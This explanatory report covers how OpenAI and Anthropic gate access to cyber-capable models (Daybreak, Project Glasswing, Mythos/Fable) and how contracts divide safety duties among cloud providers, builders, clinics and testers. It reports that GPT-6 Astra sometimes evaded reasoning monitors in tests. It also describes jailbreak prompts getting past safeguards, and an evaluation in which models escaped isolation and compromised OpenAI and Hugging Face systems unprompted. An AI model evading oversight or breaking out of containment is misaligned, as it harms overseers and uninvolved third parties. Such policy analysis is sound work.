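Developers keep records of such exchanges to look for patterns across an account, but some customers want the developer to store nothing, an arrangement called zero data retention. OpenAI does not include that arrangement in Daybreak approval. Anthropic keeps conversations with Mythos, its restricted model, for 30 days by default, according to Quick Online Tips' *What Is Claude Mythos?* (2026), and it has been preparing a system that would let eligible companies hold the records in cloud storage they control. A developer can see from the records what the specialist asked and what the model answered, but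 not whether she later ran the code against somebody else's website on a computer the developer cannot monitor.

OpenAI's monitors read the reasoning that its GPT-6 Astra model writes out while it works, and stop actions that look unauthorised. A user of ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, may be able to check the action and continue, but a task sent through the API stops. OpenAI reports in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra could sometimes evade the monitors in tests that instructed it to do so.

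Finally, OpenAI can revoke her access. An individual loses it for misconduct or for removing the security key from the account, and must then go through verification again. She keeps her ordinary ChatGPT account. Revocation blocks further restricted requests, but she still has any exploits she has already received.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview more drastically. On 7 April 2026 it announced that it would share the model only with selected organisations, in an initiative called Project Glasswing. *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company did so because the model had, in a few weeks, found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers), including some in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest had gone unnoticed for 27 years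 in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

The same skill would help an attacker. Anthropic expected comparable models to spread soon, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely", and wanted defenders to fix important software first. It said it hoped to release models of this class widely once it had new safeguards.

The named partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia. About 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, bringing the total to roughly 50. They could use the model to examine their own systems and open-source code, and Anthropic expected them to share what they learned with the rest of the industry.

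On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. It chose them mainly because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many of the new partners were vendors whose code other organisations and governments rely on. Choosing vendors makes sense for a small programme because one repair can protect thousands of customers who don't have access to the model.

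Each new partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before receiving access. The announcement does not list those requirements, explain how the 100 million estimate was made, or name the 150 organisations. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, were among those with access. A few Indian organisations also joined, but Free Press Journal could not name them in *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*. Anthropic may have good reasons to keep the names secret, since a list would also show attackers where to look for the model. But the published criterion gave organisations that hoped to join only a rough idea of what Anthropic wanted, and those that were rejected could not check the decision against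 it.

Anthropic said the initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by June. Partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities of all kinds between April and July, and Anthropic found about 5,500 more in open-source software between April and October. More than 33,000 of the combined total had received a high or critical rating by October. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, the partners' figures come from only 33 organisations. Anthropic believes the true total is at least five times higher.

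Software makers had released about 9,300 patches by then, or roughly one for every 14 known flaws. The ratio somewhat overstates the backlog, because one patch can fix several flaws and many flaws are minor. Still, it supports Anthropic's statement in June that the bottleneck was now verifying, reporting and repairing vulnerabilities rather than finding them. The partners therefore hold long lists of unrepaired flaws, which would be valuable to a thief even without the model.

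### Fable for the public, Mythos for vetted organisations

In its 2 June announcement, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet developed safeguards good enough for general release. These safeguards would have to be strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough to let defenders work. On 9 June, Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to the public as Claude Fable 5.

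Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic gives different users access to each. Fable is available to customers on paid plans or the API, but not on the free plan. When a Fable user asks about something sensitive in cybersecurity or biology, Anthropic's system passes the request to Opus, a less capable model. Mythos lacks some of these safeguards, and only vetted organisations may use it. Outside the sensitive fields, the two behave alike. A US export order interrupted access to both in June, but Anthropic has kept the arrangement and by November had extended it to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

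The release is easier to reconcile with the announcement a week earlier if Anthropic accepted less precision. Its system can send a doubtful request to Opus without deciding whether the user is honest, but some honest users then get a weaker answer.

This design also relies more on screening than Glasswing did at first. In April, outsiders could not send prompts to Mythos Preview. Now anyone with a paid Claude account can send prompts to the system in front of Fable, and a person who got past its safeguards would gain access to abilities that Anthropic meant to keep for vetted organisations. In return, millions of people with no interest in hacking can use the strongest model for ordinary work. Shevlane described this kind of separation in 2022.

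Some defenders needed answers that the safeguards blocked. Anthropic's free Cyber Verification Program already relaxed the safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models for approved professionals. On 6 October, Anthropic merged it with Glasswing into a single program with three tiers. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that all three tiers include Mythos, Opus and Sonnet, with different safeguards.

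The lowest tier, Defense Access, covers work such as studying malware and confirming vulnerabilities. Anthropic expects many companies to qualify and aims to answer applications within days. Red Team Access adds simulated attacks on systems the organisation has permission to test, and applications may take weeks. Specialized Access is for organisations that test systems such as power grids and flight controls, where a mistake could endanger lives. Existing Glasswing members moved to this tier, and Anthropic reviews each applicant for it together with the US government.

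Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test of these tiers. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 on ten multistage attack scenarios, with five attempts at each. For a user outside the programme, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access they blocked 46 at some stage, and the model completed the other four. Under Red Team Access they blocked none, and the model completed 34. The model was the same throughout, so the customer's tier accounted for nearly all the difference in completed attacks. If Anthropic grants Red Team Access to the wrong organisation, the safeguards will offer little protection against this kind of misuse, although they still block actions such as deploying ransomware.

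### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI began by checking individual users' identities automatically when it launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, and in April it added further tiers for people willing to prove that they worked in cyber defence, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* describes. Verified defenders could apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refused fewer requests and could analyse compiled software without its source code. According to Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders*, OpenAI argued that risk depends on what a model can do and also on who uses it, how they use it and what level of access they have.

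The programme grew quickly. In April OpenAI gave Microsoft access to its most capable models for security work, and in return Microsoft committed its security team to helping protect OpenAI's models and infrastructure. OpenAI then opened the programme to vetted government bodies, from federal agencies to local offices. In May it launched Daybreak, a set of security products with three levels of access. The AI Track's *OpenAI Launches Daybreak Cybersecurity Platform as a Rival to Mythos* lists these as ordinary GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access, and the specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber. In August OpenAI reorganised the restricted levels into Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

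The two companies' tiers now look fairly similar:

| Tier | Who may apply | What approved users get |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies and government bodies | Fewer refusals on some general models, for work such as malware analysis and incident response |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Businesses and other enterprises | Specialised cyber models and fewer refusals on Astra, for advanced authorised testing |
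| Anthropic: Defense Access | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers and individual researchers | Fewer blocks on defensive work |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations only | The above, plus authorised penetration tests and simulated attacks |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | A small group that tests high-risk systems | The fewest blocks |

Daybreak Blue removes much less protection than its description may suggest. OpenAI screens traffic with separate classifiers and also trains the model itself to refuse some requests. At launch, the tier switched off the classifiers that screened cybersecurity requests but left the model's training in place.

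OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares how often the company's models completed requests for advanced work, such as chaining exploits or bypassing a login. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them, or 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red access, completed 95.0%. An earlier cyber model completed 57.3%, and researchers had complained about its persistent refusals.

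The test shows that the important decision for advanced work is whether to admit someone to Red. One of OpenAI's example requests is for a tool that reads a Mac user's browser cookies without triggering the system's password prompt, and only GPT-5.6-Cyber provided it. A tester might need such a tool to show a client what a thief could steal, but a thief might use it to steal the cookies. Most of the requests in the test are outside what Blue is for, so the test does not show how well that tier serves somebody who is cleaning up after an attack.

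OpenAI says that a purchase or commercial agreement cannot guarantee approval, and that it considers an applicant's identity, intended use and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. It does not publish how much weight each factor carries. Approved customers may use Daybreak only for internal security work and may not resell it or build it into a product. A separate programme lets security companies use the models in services for their clients, though ITPro reports that direct access stays with the participating companies.

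By September OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces. That month, its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support over about six months. Water and electricity operators, local governments, small banks and open-source maintainers have priority. Although much of the sum is presumably a discount on OpenAI's own services, it could matter to a small utility that would pass the identity checks but could not otherwise afford the model.

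### What OpenAI held back with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI classifies its models by danger under its Preparedness Framework, which it wrote for itself and first published in 2023. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, the most capable general model in this system, OpenAI could not rule out rating it Critical, the framework's top level for cyber capability. It announced this on 7 August 2026 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model is rated Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a general goal.

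On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra qualified. The model had scored 100% on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws, but OpenAI worried that examples from the test had been in its training data. So it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, and it also used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it took over a computer through a well-protected browser after the browser opened a single file.

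OpenAI released Astra two days later, first to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak. Paying ChatGPT users and API customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). They received the model with its ordinary cyber safeguards. At first only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work, and OpenAI planned to extend that access to Daybreak Blue later.

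Astra's safeguards were stricter than before. It refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to get round them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one prompt in 12 still got past the model itself, which is one reason OpenAI also uses classifiers and monitoring. The company warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the limits would also stop some agencies and businesses from repairing their own systems.

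OpenAI has been slow to extend reduced refusals on its more capable models to Blue users. In mid-November it was still working on this, and it told Blue users who wanted fewer refusals to choose less capable models. At the end of the month, a Blue user could get reduced refusals on Astra only within an organisation that already had Red approval. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red approval in every case. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI introduced on 5 November, requires both Red and a further approval.

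### A small group or a wide one

Anthropic intended Glasswing to give a small group of partners who maintain widely used software time to repair the worst flaws before many other companies had models of the Mythos class. In June, it expected that to happen within six to 12 months, and it feared that some companies would release their models without safeguards. Keeping the group small also meant that Anthropic had fewer partners to supervise and that the model could leak from fewer places.

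OpenAI argued in the spring that this left too many people undefended. In *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*, Gold quotes Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, as saying that the company should not "be the sole determinants of who gets access to our tools". She wanted protection for everyone who needs it, not only the largest and richest companies. On this view, attackers need only one unprotected town hall or clinic, and its staff cannot wait for someone else to choose a vendor for them.

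Both arguments have merit, but the companies' practices have converged more than their rhetoric. OpenAI reviews every application, withholds its best cyber models from most verified defenders and cannot always tell a rejected applicant why, which is hard to reconcile with Baker's position. Anthropic said in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools, and it now accepts applications from individual researchers. By 9 June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) already described the two as converging on selective access. They still differ in how far they involve the government in choosing users and in how they treat individuals who want their strongest models.

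The best evidence for limiting access to a small group is the number of serious flaws that Glasswing partners found. It suggests that early access helped those who had it, but it does not show that withholding the model from everyone else prevented any attacks, because nobody knows what would have happened after a wider release. Some critics doubted that Mythos Preview was exceptional. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new Trusted Access program gives Microsoft its most capable models* reports their argument that open-source models could already do similar things, and adds that an early study supported Anthropic's claims only to a limited degree. If the critics were right, withholding the model gave defenders little extra time.

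The head start was short. OpenAI gave Astra its Critical rating less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. However, the companies use different scales, and OpenAI did not release Astra without safeguards. By October, partners had patched only a fraction of the known flaws. One could conclude that defenders needed a longer head start, or that more of them should have had the tools from the beginning.

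Outsiders may gain access to a model even when its developer limits it to a small group. The Verge Today's *Openai daybreak security ai* mentions that at least a few unauthorised parties gained access to Mythos, but this is a passing remark on an obscure site and needs better confirmation.

OpenAI's evidence for wide access is mostly about scale and capability. It has approved thousands of defenders, but that number measures how many people have the tools, not what they have achieved with them. In a testimonial that OpenAI chose to publish, the security company SpecterOps said GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had failed to complete after weeks of occasional effort. OpenAI's own researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find a serious flaw in V8, which Google fixed, and GPT-6 Cyber found at least 81 new flaws in the Firefox browser. These are real benefits, but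 a company could get them with a restricted model and a good research team.

Some security researchers think OpenAI has not gone far enough. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports their complaint that the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the protections removed. The complaint is plausible and would become stronger if open-weight models improved.

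The two companies' published figures don't include how many approved users later misused their access, which would be the most useful number. A low misuse rate among thousands of Daybreak members would support wide access, while a high rate would support Anthropic's original caution. The available evidence gives good reason to provide defenders with capable models early, but it doesn't establish how many defenders should get them.

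### Exclusion by territory and ownership

A company in a country that the developer does not serve cannot gain access by improving its application, as a water company in Ohio could, even if its purpose is honest. OpenAI, for example, does not offer Daybreak in every region and cannot approve people outside the regions it covers, although they may still be able to use ChatGPT.

Before September 2025, a company headquartered in China could get around Anthropic's location-based rules by using Claude through a subsidiary in Singapore. Anthropic closed this gap with its rule on ownership and control. It argued that the Chinese authorities can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever their subsidiaries operate. It also worried that such companies would use Claude to help build competing models.

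Suppose a Chinese group owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a software firm in the Netherlands. The group's interest in the Dutch firm is only 36% (60% of 60%), but it controls the firm through the holding company. American financial sanctions treat the company at the top of a chain of majority stakes as owning every company below it. Anthropic's rule probably covers the Dutch firm too, because the rule applies to control in general and gives majority ownership only as an example.

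The November 2026 version, which also covers employees working abroad, can produce odd results. It would exclude a French engineer at the Paris office of a Russian-owned firm because of her employer, but not a Russian citizen at a French-owned firm in the same building.

Anthropic has to find out who owns a customer before it can apply the rule, and intermediaries make this difficult. A subsidiary's registration may not reveal its ultimate owner. A reseller or cloud provider may hold the billing records, so Anthropic sees only that intermediary. Some users disguise their location by routing traffic through another country. Chinese firms reportedly used all these methods to reach Claude after the 2025 rule.

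Developers can look for signs such as shared payment details, or one account that seems to serve many unrelated people. These signs are suggestive at best, because a university or large employer may also send thousands of people's requests through one connection. A developer that acts on every suspicion will cut off legitimate customers. Company registers help developers check who owns a customer, but they are incomplete in many countries, and shares can change hands after a check.

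For their most sensitive services, the developers avoid part of this problem by dealing with users more directly. OpenAI forbids Daybreak customers from passing on their access. A person who uses Claude through another company's coding tool can apply for Anthropic's two lower cyber tiers only by linking a verified Anthropic profile. Anthropic does not offer Specialized Access through such platforms.

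## Safety duties that contracts place on partners

Many people use a frontier model through a partner, without dealing with its developer. Cloud providers such as Amazon and Google sell access to Claude on their own platforms. Other businesses build products on a model, vetted security specialists use less restricted versions on their clients' behalf, and outside testing firms check models for dangerous behaviour.

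These partners accept different duties. A cloud provider reports on use, while a builder is responsible for what its own customers do. A security specialist must not share the model and must stay within the limits of each job. A testing firm may work with a model whose safeguards have been weakened, so it must also keep that model contained.

An imaginary software firm in Nairobi sells clinics a triage tool, which sorts patients by how urgently they need care. A patient describes her symptoms on her phone. The firm's software sends the description to Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models, and Claude suggests how urgent the case is. A nurse at the clinic sees the suggestion and decides whom to treat first.

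A patient who types symptoms into a clinic's AI tool counts as a user under Anthropic's usage policy, even if Anthropic never learns the clinic's name.

### What the cloud provider passes on

Anthropic has had only a limited view of what customers do with its models through cloud platforms. Under an older version of its terms for Bedrock, Anthropic received "usage data" from Amazon to monitor compliance with its usage policy. The data included the volume of a customer's requests and alerts about harmful content, but not the requests or answers themselves. In March 2024, Anthropic had a very similar clause for customers of Google's cloud, though its example mentioned only volume (Anthropic, 2024).

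This arrangement protects the patient's privacy, since Anthropic does not need to read about her symptoms. It also makes the rules harder to enforce, because Anthropic cannot tell from the triage requests whether a nurse reads the suggestions.

Both sets of terms bound the customer to Anthropic's usage policy even though the customer used the model through another company's cloud. Under terms like these, the Nairobi firm has duties to Amazon, which supplies the service, and to Anthropic, which it may never have spoken to.

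Anthropic also applies its rules through ordinary resellers. In 2025 Carahsoft, which sells technology to US public bodies, supplied Claude on terms that required Anthropic's customers and their users to follow the usage policy. Under those terms, a US government body had to comply only with federal law in carrying out its duties under the data-processing agreement, a concession that a small firm in Nairobi, for example, is unlikely to get.

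The firm may build Claude into its triage tool, but it may not sell the clinics access to Claude itself. Anthropic's usage policy forbids reselling or relaying the model "through unauthorized means". This limits the number of intermediaries, so there are fewer places where Anthropic can't tell who is using the model.

### Why a builder answers for its users

The patient has agreed to the clinic's terms, or perhaps the firm's, but has probably never seen Anthropic's. Anthropic can block her requests but would struggle to sue her for breaking a contract she never accepted. So Anthropic turns to the firm, which has accepted Anthropic's terms and can decide which clinics to serve.

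Flow-down terms make the customer pass the developer's rules on to its own users. Anthropic's earlier terms for direct customers required "reasonable efforts" to ensure that end users followed the usage policy, and the older cloud terms used the same phrase. A firm that had written sensible rules for its clinics and acted on complaints could argue that it had met this duty, even if one clinic broke the policy.

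The current version is stricter. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which apply to businesses that buy access directly, provide that "Customer and its Users may only use the Services in compliance with these Terms". The clause does not mention effort, so if a user breaks the usage policy, the customer's service is being used outside the contract, however careful the customer has been.

Suppose a receptionist at one clinic discovers that the triage tool will answer any question and uses it to write fraudulent emails. If the Nairobi firm were a direct customer, Anthropic could suspend the firm's access as soon as it reasonably believed that "any User" was breaking the rules. Anthropic could limit the suspension to part of the service but would not have to, so every other clinic might lose the triage tool too.

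It makes sense to put this duty on the builder, because the builder knows which clinic sent a request and what the tool is for, so it can recognise misuse that would look innocent to Anthropic. It can also close one clinic's account without affecting the others, and prevent much of the misuse by designing the tool to reject anything that is not a description of symptoms.

However, the contract makes a small firm responsible for its users without providing the means to supervise them. The firm may have five programmers and no one who investigates abuse, while Amazon and Anthropic have whole teams that do and can compare patterns across many customers.

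The law firm Marks & Clerk advises companies that build on Claude to check whether their own terms cover conduct that could put them in breach. It also wonders whether there will be more cases against builders that fail to enforce Anthropic's rules. The Nairobi firm can address this by copying the relevant bans into its contract with each clinic and keeping the right to suspend a clinic that breaks them.

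Direct customers must also cooperate with Anthropic's "reasonable requests for information", including requests to verify who they are and how they use the service. This lets Anthropic seek information beyond its own data. But it has to ask first, and it has little reason to ask about a customer that pays its bills and attracts no attention.

### The nurse's review

Anthropic's usage policy lists triage twice among high-risk uses, as a medical recommendation and as a decision about access to healthcare. A qualified person must therefore review Claude's triage suggestions before a clinic acts on them. The reviewer must have the training or experience to evaluate them, and a licence if the law requires one for that work. The reviewer also remains responsible for the accuracy of what the clinic delivers or decides.

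The policy leaves open whether the firm or the clinic has to provide this person. It applies to "anyone who uses our products" to make such a recommendation, which covers both. The clinic is the obvious choice because it has the nurses, but the firm needs to put this in writing. Otherwise each could assume the other had arranged the review.

In its August 2025 policy update, Anthropic explained that the high-risk requirements applied to outputs meant for consumers, not to dealings between businesses. A company that sold software to clinics and showed Claude's suggestions only to nurses could have argued that it was exempt. The current policy has no general exemption for dealings between businesses.

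It does exempt some related work. For example, the tool may help a patient understand a diagnosis her doctor has already given, without a nurse reviewing each answer. The exception for decisions wholly in someone's favour also covers giving people places on healthcare programmes, but is little use in triage, because moving one patient up the queue moves another down.

The patient must also receive a notice that AI was involved, but the notice does not have to mention Claude or Anthropic. A patient who thinks the tool misjudged her case can complain to the clinic, but she may not know that Anthropic has rules about how the clinic should use it.

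The table follows the duties down the chain.

| Who owes the duty, and to whom | What it involves | Who could notice a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider to Anthropic | Data about use, under the older cloud terms | Anthropic, without seeing the patient's text |
| Software firm to Anthropic | Use within the policy, by the firm and by its clinics | Anthropic, if an alert or a complaint leads it to ask |
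| Clinic to software firm | Whatever their own contract requires, such as review by a nurse | The firm, if it keeps records of the reviews |
| Clinic to patient | A notice about AI and a proper review | The patient can see the notice but not the review |

The duty to review matters most to the patient and is the hardest for outsiders to check. The firm is best placed to notice when a tired nurse accepts 200 suggestions in a row without reading them.

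The firm's software could record how long each nurse looked at suggestions and how often she changed them. If she approved every case within two seconds, the firm would have good reason to call the clinic. The usage policy does not require the firm to keep such records, and a clinic might prefer a supplier that didn't keep them.

### Security, incidents and confidentiality

A direct customer is responsible for everything that happens under its account, and must tell Anthropic promptly if it believes someone has compromised the account. If a thief stole the Nairobi firm's login details and used them to write malware, the firm could not wait until the end of the month to report the theft.

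This duty to report covers compromised accounts, not harm to patients. If the tool rates three children with pneumonia as low priority and the nurse catches only two of the mistakes, the clause does not apply, because no one has broken into the account. The usage policy invites users to report inaccurate or harmful answers but does not require them to. Medical regulators may impose stricter duties on the clinic, but a regulator in Kenya would not necessarily pass what it learned to Anthropic.

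That is a weakness, because the same mistake could occur in other clinics that use other companies' software. Anthropic could look for the pattern if it heard about the first case. Developers have more formal arrangements for serious incidents of their own. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, provides for triage, investigation and reporting to outside bodies, but a wrong answer in one clinic may never enter that process.

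Under the direct terms, the firm's confidential information includes everything the firm and its users send to Claude and everything Claude sends back. Anthropic may not train its models on this information and must protect it with at least reasonable care. If a court demands a copy, Anthropic must normally warn the firm before handing it over.

The same clause restricts what the firm may pass on. Suppose Anthropic told the firm in confidence that Claude tended to underestimate breathing problems in infants. The firm could share this with employees, agents and advisers who needed to know and had promised to keep it secret. On a strict reading, it could not tell the clinics, which are its customers, unless the law required it or Anthropic agreed. Anthropic would surely agree, but a safety warning should not depend on permission, and a clearer contract would exempt such warnings.

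### Who pays when something goes wrong

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses if a third party sues. Anthropic and its direct customers each give one, covering different risks.

Anthropic keeps part of the copyright risk. If somebody claims that a customer's paid use of Claude infringes their intellectual property, Anthropic will defend the customer and pay any judgment. The promise does not apply to the extent that the claim arises from the customer's own data, the customer's changes to Claude's output, or the combination of Claude with other technology. The last exception could matter to a firm whose whole product is such a combination.

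The customer takes on the risk of misuse. It must defend Anthropic against claims related to data the customer supplied and claims related to violations of the usage policy by the customer or its users. Anthropic loses this protection to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own fraud, deliberate misconduct, violation of law or breach of contract.

For most other losses, neither side can recover lost profits or similar indirect damage, and neither can recover more than the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. This limit does not apply to the indemnities.

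To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the Nairobi firm buys directly from Anthropic and has paid it $30,000 over the past year. A cloud customer's contract may divide the risks differently.

- Anthropic carelessly leaks the firm's data, and the firm spends $200,000 on putting things right. It can recover at most $30,000.
- A clinic lets the tool run the queue with no nurse, a patient dies, and her family wins $500,000 from Anthropic in court. The firm has to pay all of it, plus the cost of the defence, although the clinic caused the breach.

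The firm could try to recover the $500,000 from the clinic, if their contract allows it and the clinic has the money. An insurer might cover some of it. Without either, one clinic's shortcut could bankrupt the firm.

In the hardest case, everyone follows the rules, but the nurse reads the suggestion carefully and wrongly agrees with it. Nobody has breached the usage policy, so the part of the firm's indemnity that covers breaches does not apply, although a lawyer might argue that the claim is "related to" the data the firm supplied. Anthropic offers the service "as is", does not promise that its answers are accurate, and leaves the customer to judge whether they suit the purpose. Between the two companies, the firm therefore bears most of the risk of a wrong answer.

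The patient did not sign the contract between Anthropic and the firm, so its limits do not normally bind her, and she can sue whoever the law holds responsible. It is much harder to say whether a court would hold a developer liable for an answer that a nurse had reviewed, and the contract cannot settle that question.

A dispute over the contract would be expensive for a firm of this size. Outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain, California law governs the direct terms, and a single arbitrator in San Francisco decides most disputes. Few companies would arbitrate there to recover $30,000. Anthropic also accepts no liability for losses from suspending a customer's access, so a firm that lost its clinics during a mistaken suspension could claim little.

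TechTarget's *Business vs. provider* notes that customers can sometimes negotiate over who bears such risks. It also explains that providers keep detailed rules in a separate policy because they can change a policy on their own, while changing the contract requires both sides to agree. The difference is smaller under Anthropic's standard terms, which the company can also change on its own with 30 days' notice. A customer that dislikes the new terms can leave.

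These terms are common in business software. Suppliers routinely cap their liability, since few would sell a $30,000 service if it exposed them to unlimited claims. But Anthropic's usage policy is supposed to protect people like the patient, and the firm's financial incentive is mostly to protect Anthropic. The firm can do both by making sure that a nurse reads each suggestion, but it could instead give the clinic a longer contract to sign, which would protect Anthropic without protecting the patient.

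### Security companies that hold the model for their clients

Specialists who use less restricted models need a different kind of contract, because their clients want the model's results and do not need the model itself. OpenAI created the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program for such specialists. At launch, partners could use GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access in the products and services they sold, according to ITPro's *OpenAI expands 'Daybreak' cyber program*.

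OpenAI expanded the programme on 10 August 2026. Help Net Security's *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings* lists 16 companies. Nine are security and services firms, including Accenture, IBM, KPMG and NCC Group. The other seven are technology partners, such as Cisco, Cloudflare and CrowdStrike. They can choose between Daybreak Blue and the less restricted Daybreak Red, depending on the work.

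If the Nairobi firm hired one of these companies to test its triage tool, the tester would run the model and the firm would receive the findings, perhaps with help fixing the flaws, but not access to the model. This makes sense for the firm, which probably has nobody who could use a specialised cyber model safely, and for OpenAI, which has to supervise one experienced partner instead of hundreds of small clients. An executive at Sophos, one of the partners, told Help Net Security that the arrangement would help organisations "unable to deploy these models on their own".

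Help Net Security found that no fixed set of safeguards applied everywhere. Depending on the job, they can include identity checks, a defined scope for the test, logs, monitoring and human oversight. The partner and its client agree on the boundaries and review the findings. A bank with experienced lawyers will probably insist on complete logs and a named person who can stop the test, while the Nairobi firm might not know that it could ask for them.

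Some flexibility is reasonable, because a test of a live hospital system needs more care than a review of old source code. But OpenAI could set a public minimum and let partners add safeguards to it. Without a minimum, a client has to trust the partner's judgment or buy advice from another security company.

OpenAI keeps some control over its partners beyond identity checks and the ability to revoke access. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) describes a plan OpenAI published in April, under which higher-trust users face additional monitoring. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* also mentions legal attestations, which are formal declarations by the user. These measures help OpenAI spot a partner that behaves suspiciously, but they are less useful for spotting one that goes beyond what a client agreed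 to, because the client and the partner set those limits between themselves.

TechInformed also warns that working through intermediaries shifts more of the risk of oversight onto them. It cites a report by the security company Guardz in which the abuse of remote-management tools, which IT contractors use to maintain their clients' computers, accounted for 26% of detections. The figure comes from one company's data and does not concern AI models, but it shows that contractors are attractive targets, because breaking into one can give access to many clients. A partner that holds a powerful cyber model is an even more attractive target.

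Partners may also help to write the rules they work under. ReliaQuest, a security company that joined the programme in July, agreed to contribute to safety standards, ways to reduce abuse and controls for monitoring AI use, according to Verdict's *ReliaQuest, OpenAI partner to expedite enterprise AI cyber defence*. ReliaQuest has practical experience that OpenAI lacks, so its advice is probably worth having. But it also sells the services those standards would govern, so it has an interest in rules it can easily meet.

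ReliaQuest also works with Anthropic. Since May, its platform has let security teams monitor the activity logs of Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's service for large organisations. Products like this could fill some of the gaps in the Nairobi chain, at least for customers that can afford them, but they report to the customer, not to the patient or the developer.

### Testing a model with its safeguards reduced

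A firm that tests models for a developer often has to do things ordinary users are not allowed to do, such as bypassing safeguards, so it needs the developer's permission first. It also needs an agreement on what happens if a test goes wrong, because the firm would face harsh penalties under the ordinary rules.

Under Anthropic's usage policy, users are responsible for the actions of any agent they deploy (a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser). Direct customers are also responsible for all activity under their accounts. A testing firm that had signed only these terms would be responsible if an agent left the test environment and damaged a stranger's computers, even if nobody had told it to. This rule is fair to a company that deploys an agent carelessly, but less fair to one that the developer has asked to find out whether the agent would do such a thing.

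In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran internal cybersecurity evaluations on models with reduced safeguards so that staff could measure what the models were capable of. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, as well as systems belonging to Hugging Face, the company that hosts open models. OpenAI had not instructed them to target Hugging Face. According to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*, OpenAI took days to find out.

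In that incident, OpenAI had built the models, designed the test and run it on its own systems, so it was clearly responsible for monitoring. But if two companies share the work, each may assume the other has checked the network settings or is reading the alerts. Their contract should therefore name the people who will isolate the model, monitor it, stop it and warn anyone it harms.

Even a very good contract would have done little for Hugging Face. A developer and a tester can agree on which of them will pay, but the victim is not a party to their agreement, cannot enforce it, and has to rely on the general law, as the patient in Nairobi does.

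### OpenAI's proposal to turn such duties into law

In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of cybersecurity proposals published on 21 October 2026, OpenAI argued that its investigation of the incident showed a need for stronger safety and security standards across the industry. It asked governments to impose them.

The duties would fall on four groups: frontier developers, companies that host and run models, "deployers" that offer models or AI applications to end users, and the users themselves. Each would have to secure "the systems they control". In the Nairobi example, Amazon is the host, the software firm is the deployer and the clinic is a user. The patient may also be a user, though a sensible law would require little of her beyond basic precautions such as locking her phone.

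Control is a better basis than bargaining power for dividing safety duties. Anthropic's contract can make a five-person firm pay for a clinic's mistake because the firm needs Claude more than Anthropic needs the firm. Under OpenAI's principle, which assigns duties according to control, the clinic would be responsible for its own computers, the firm for its software and Amazon for its servers. A regulator could also act against any of them without waiting for another company to complain.

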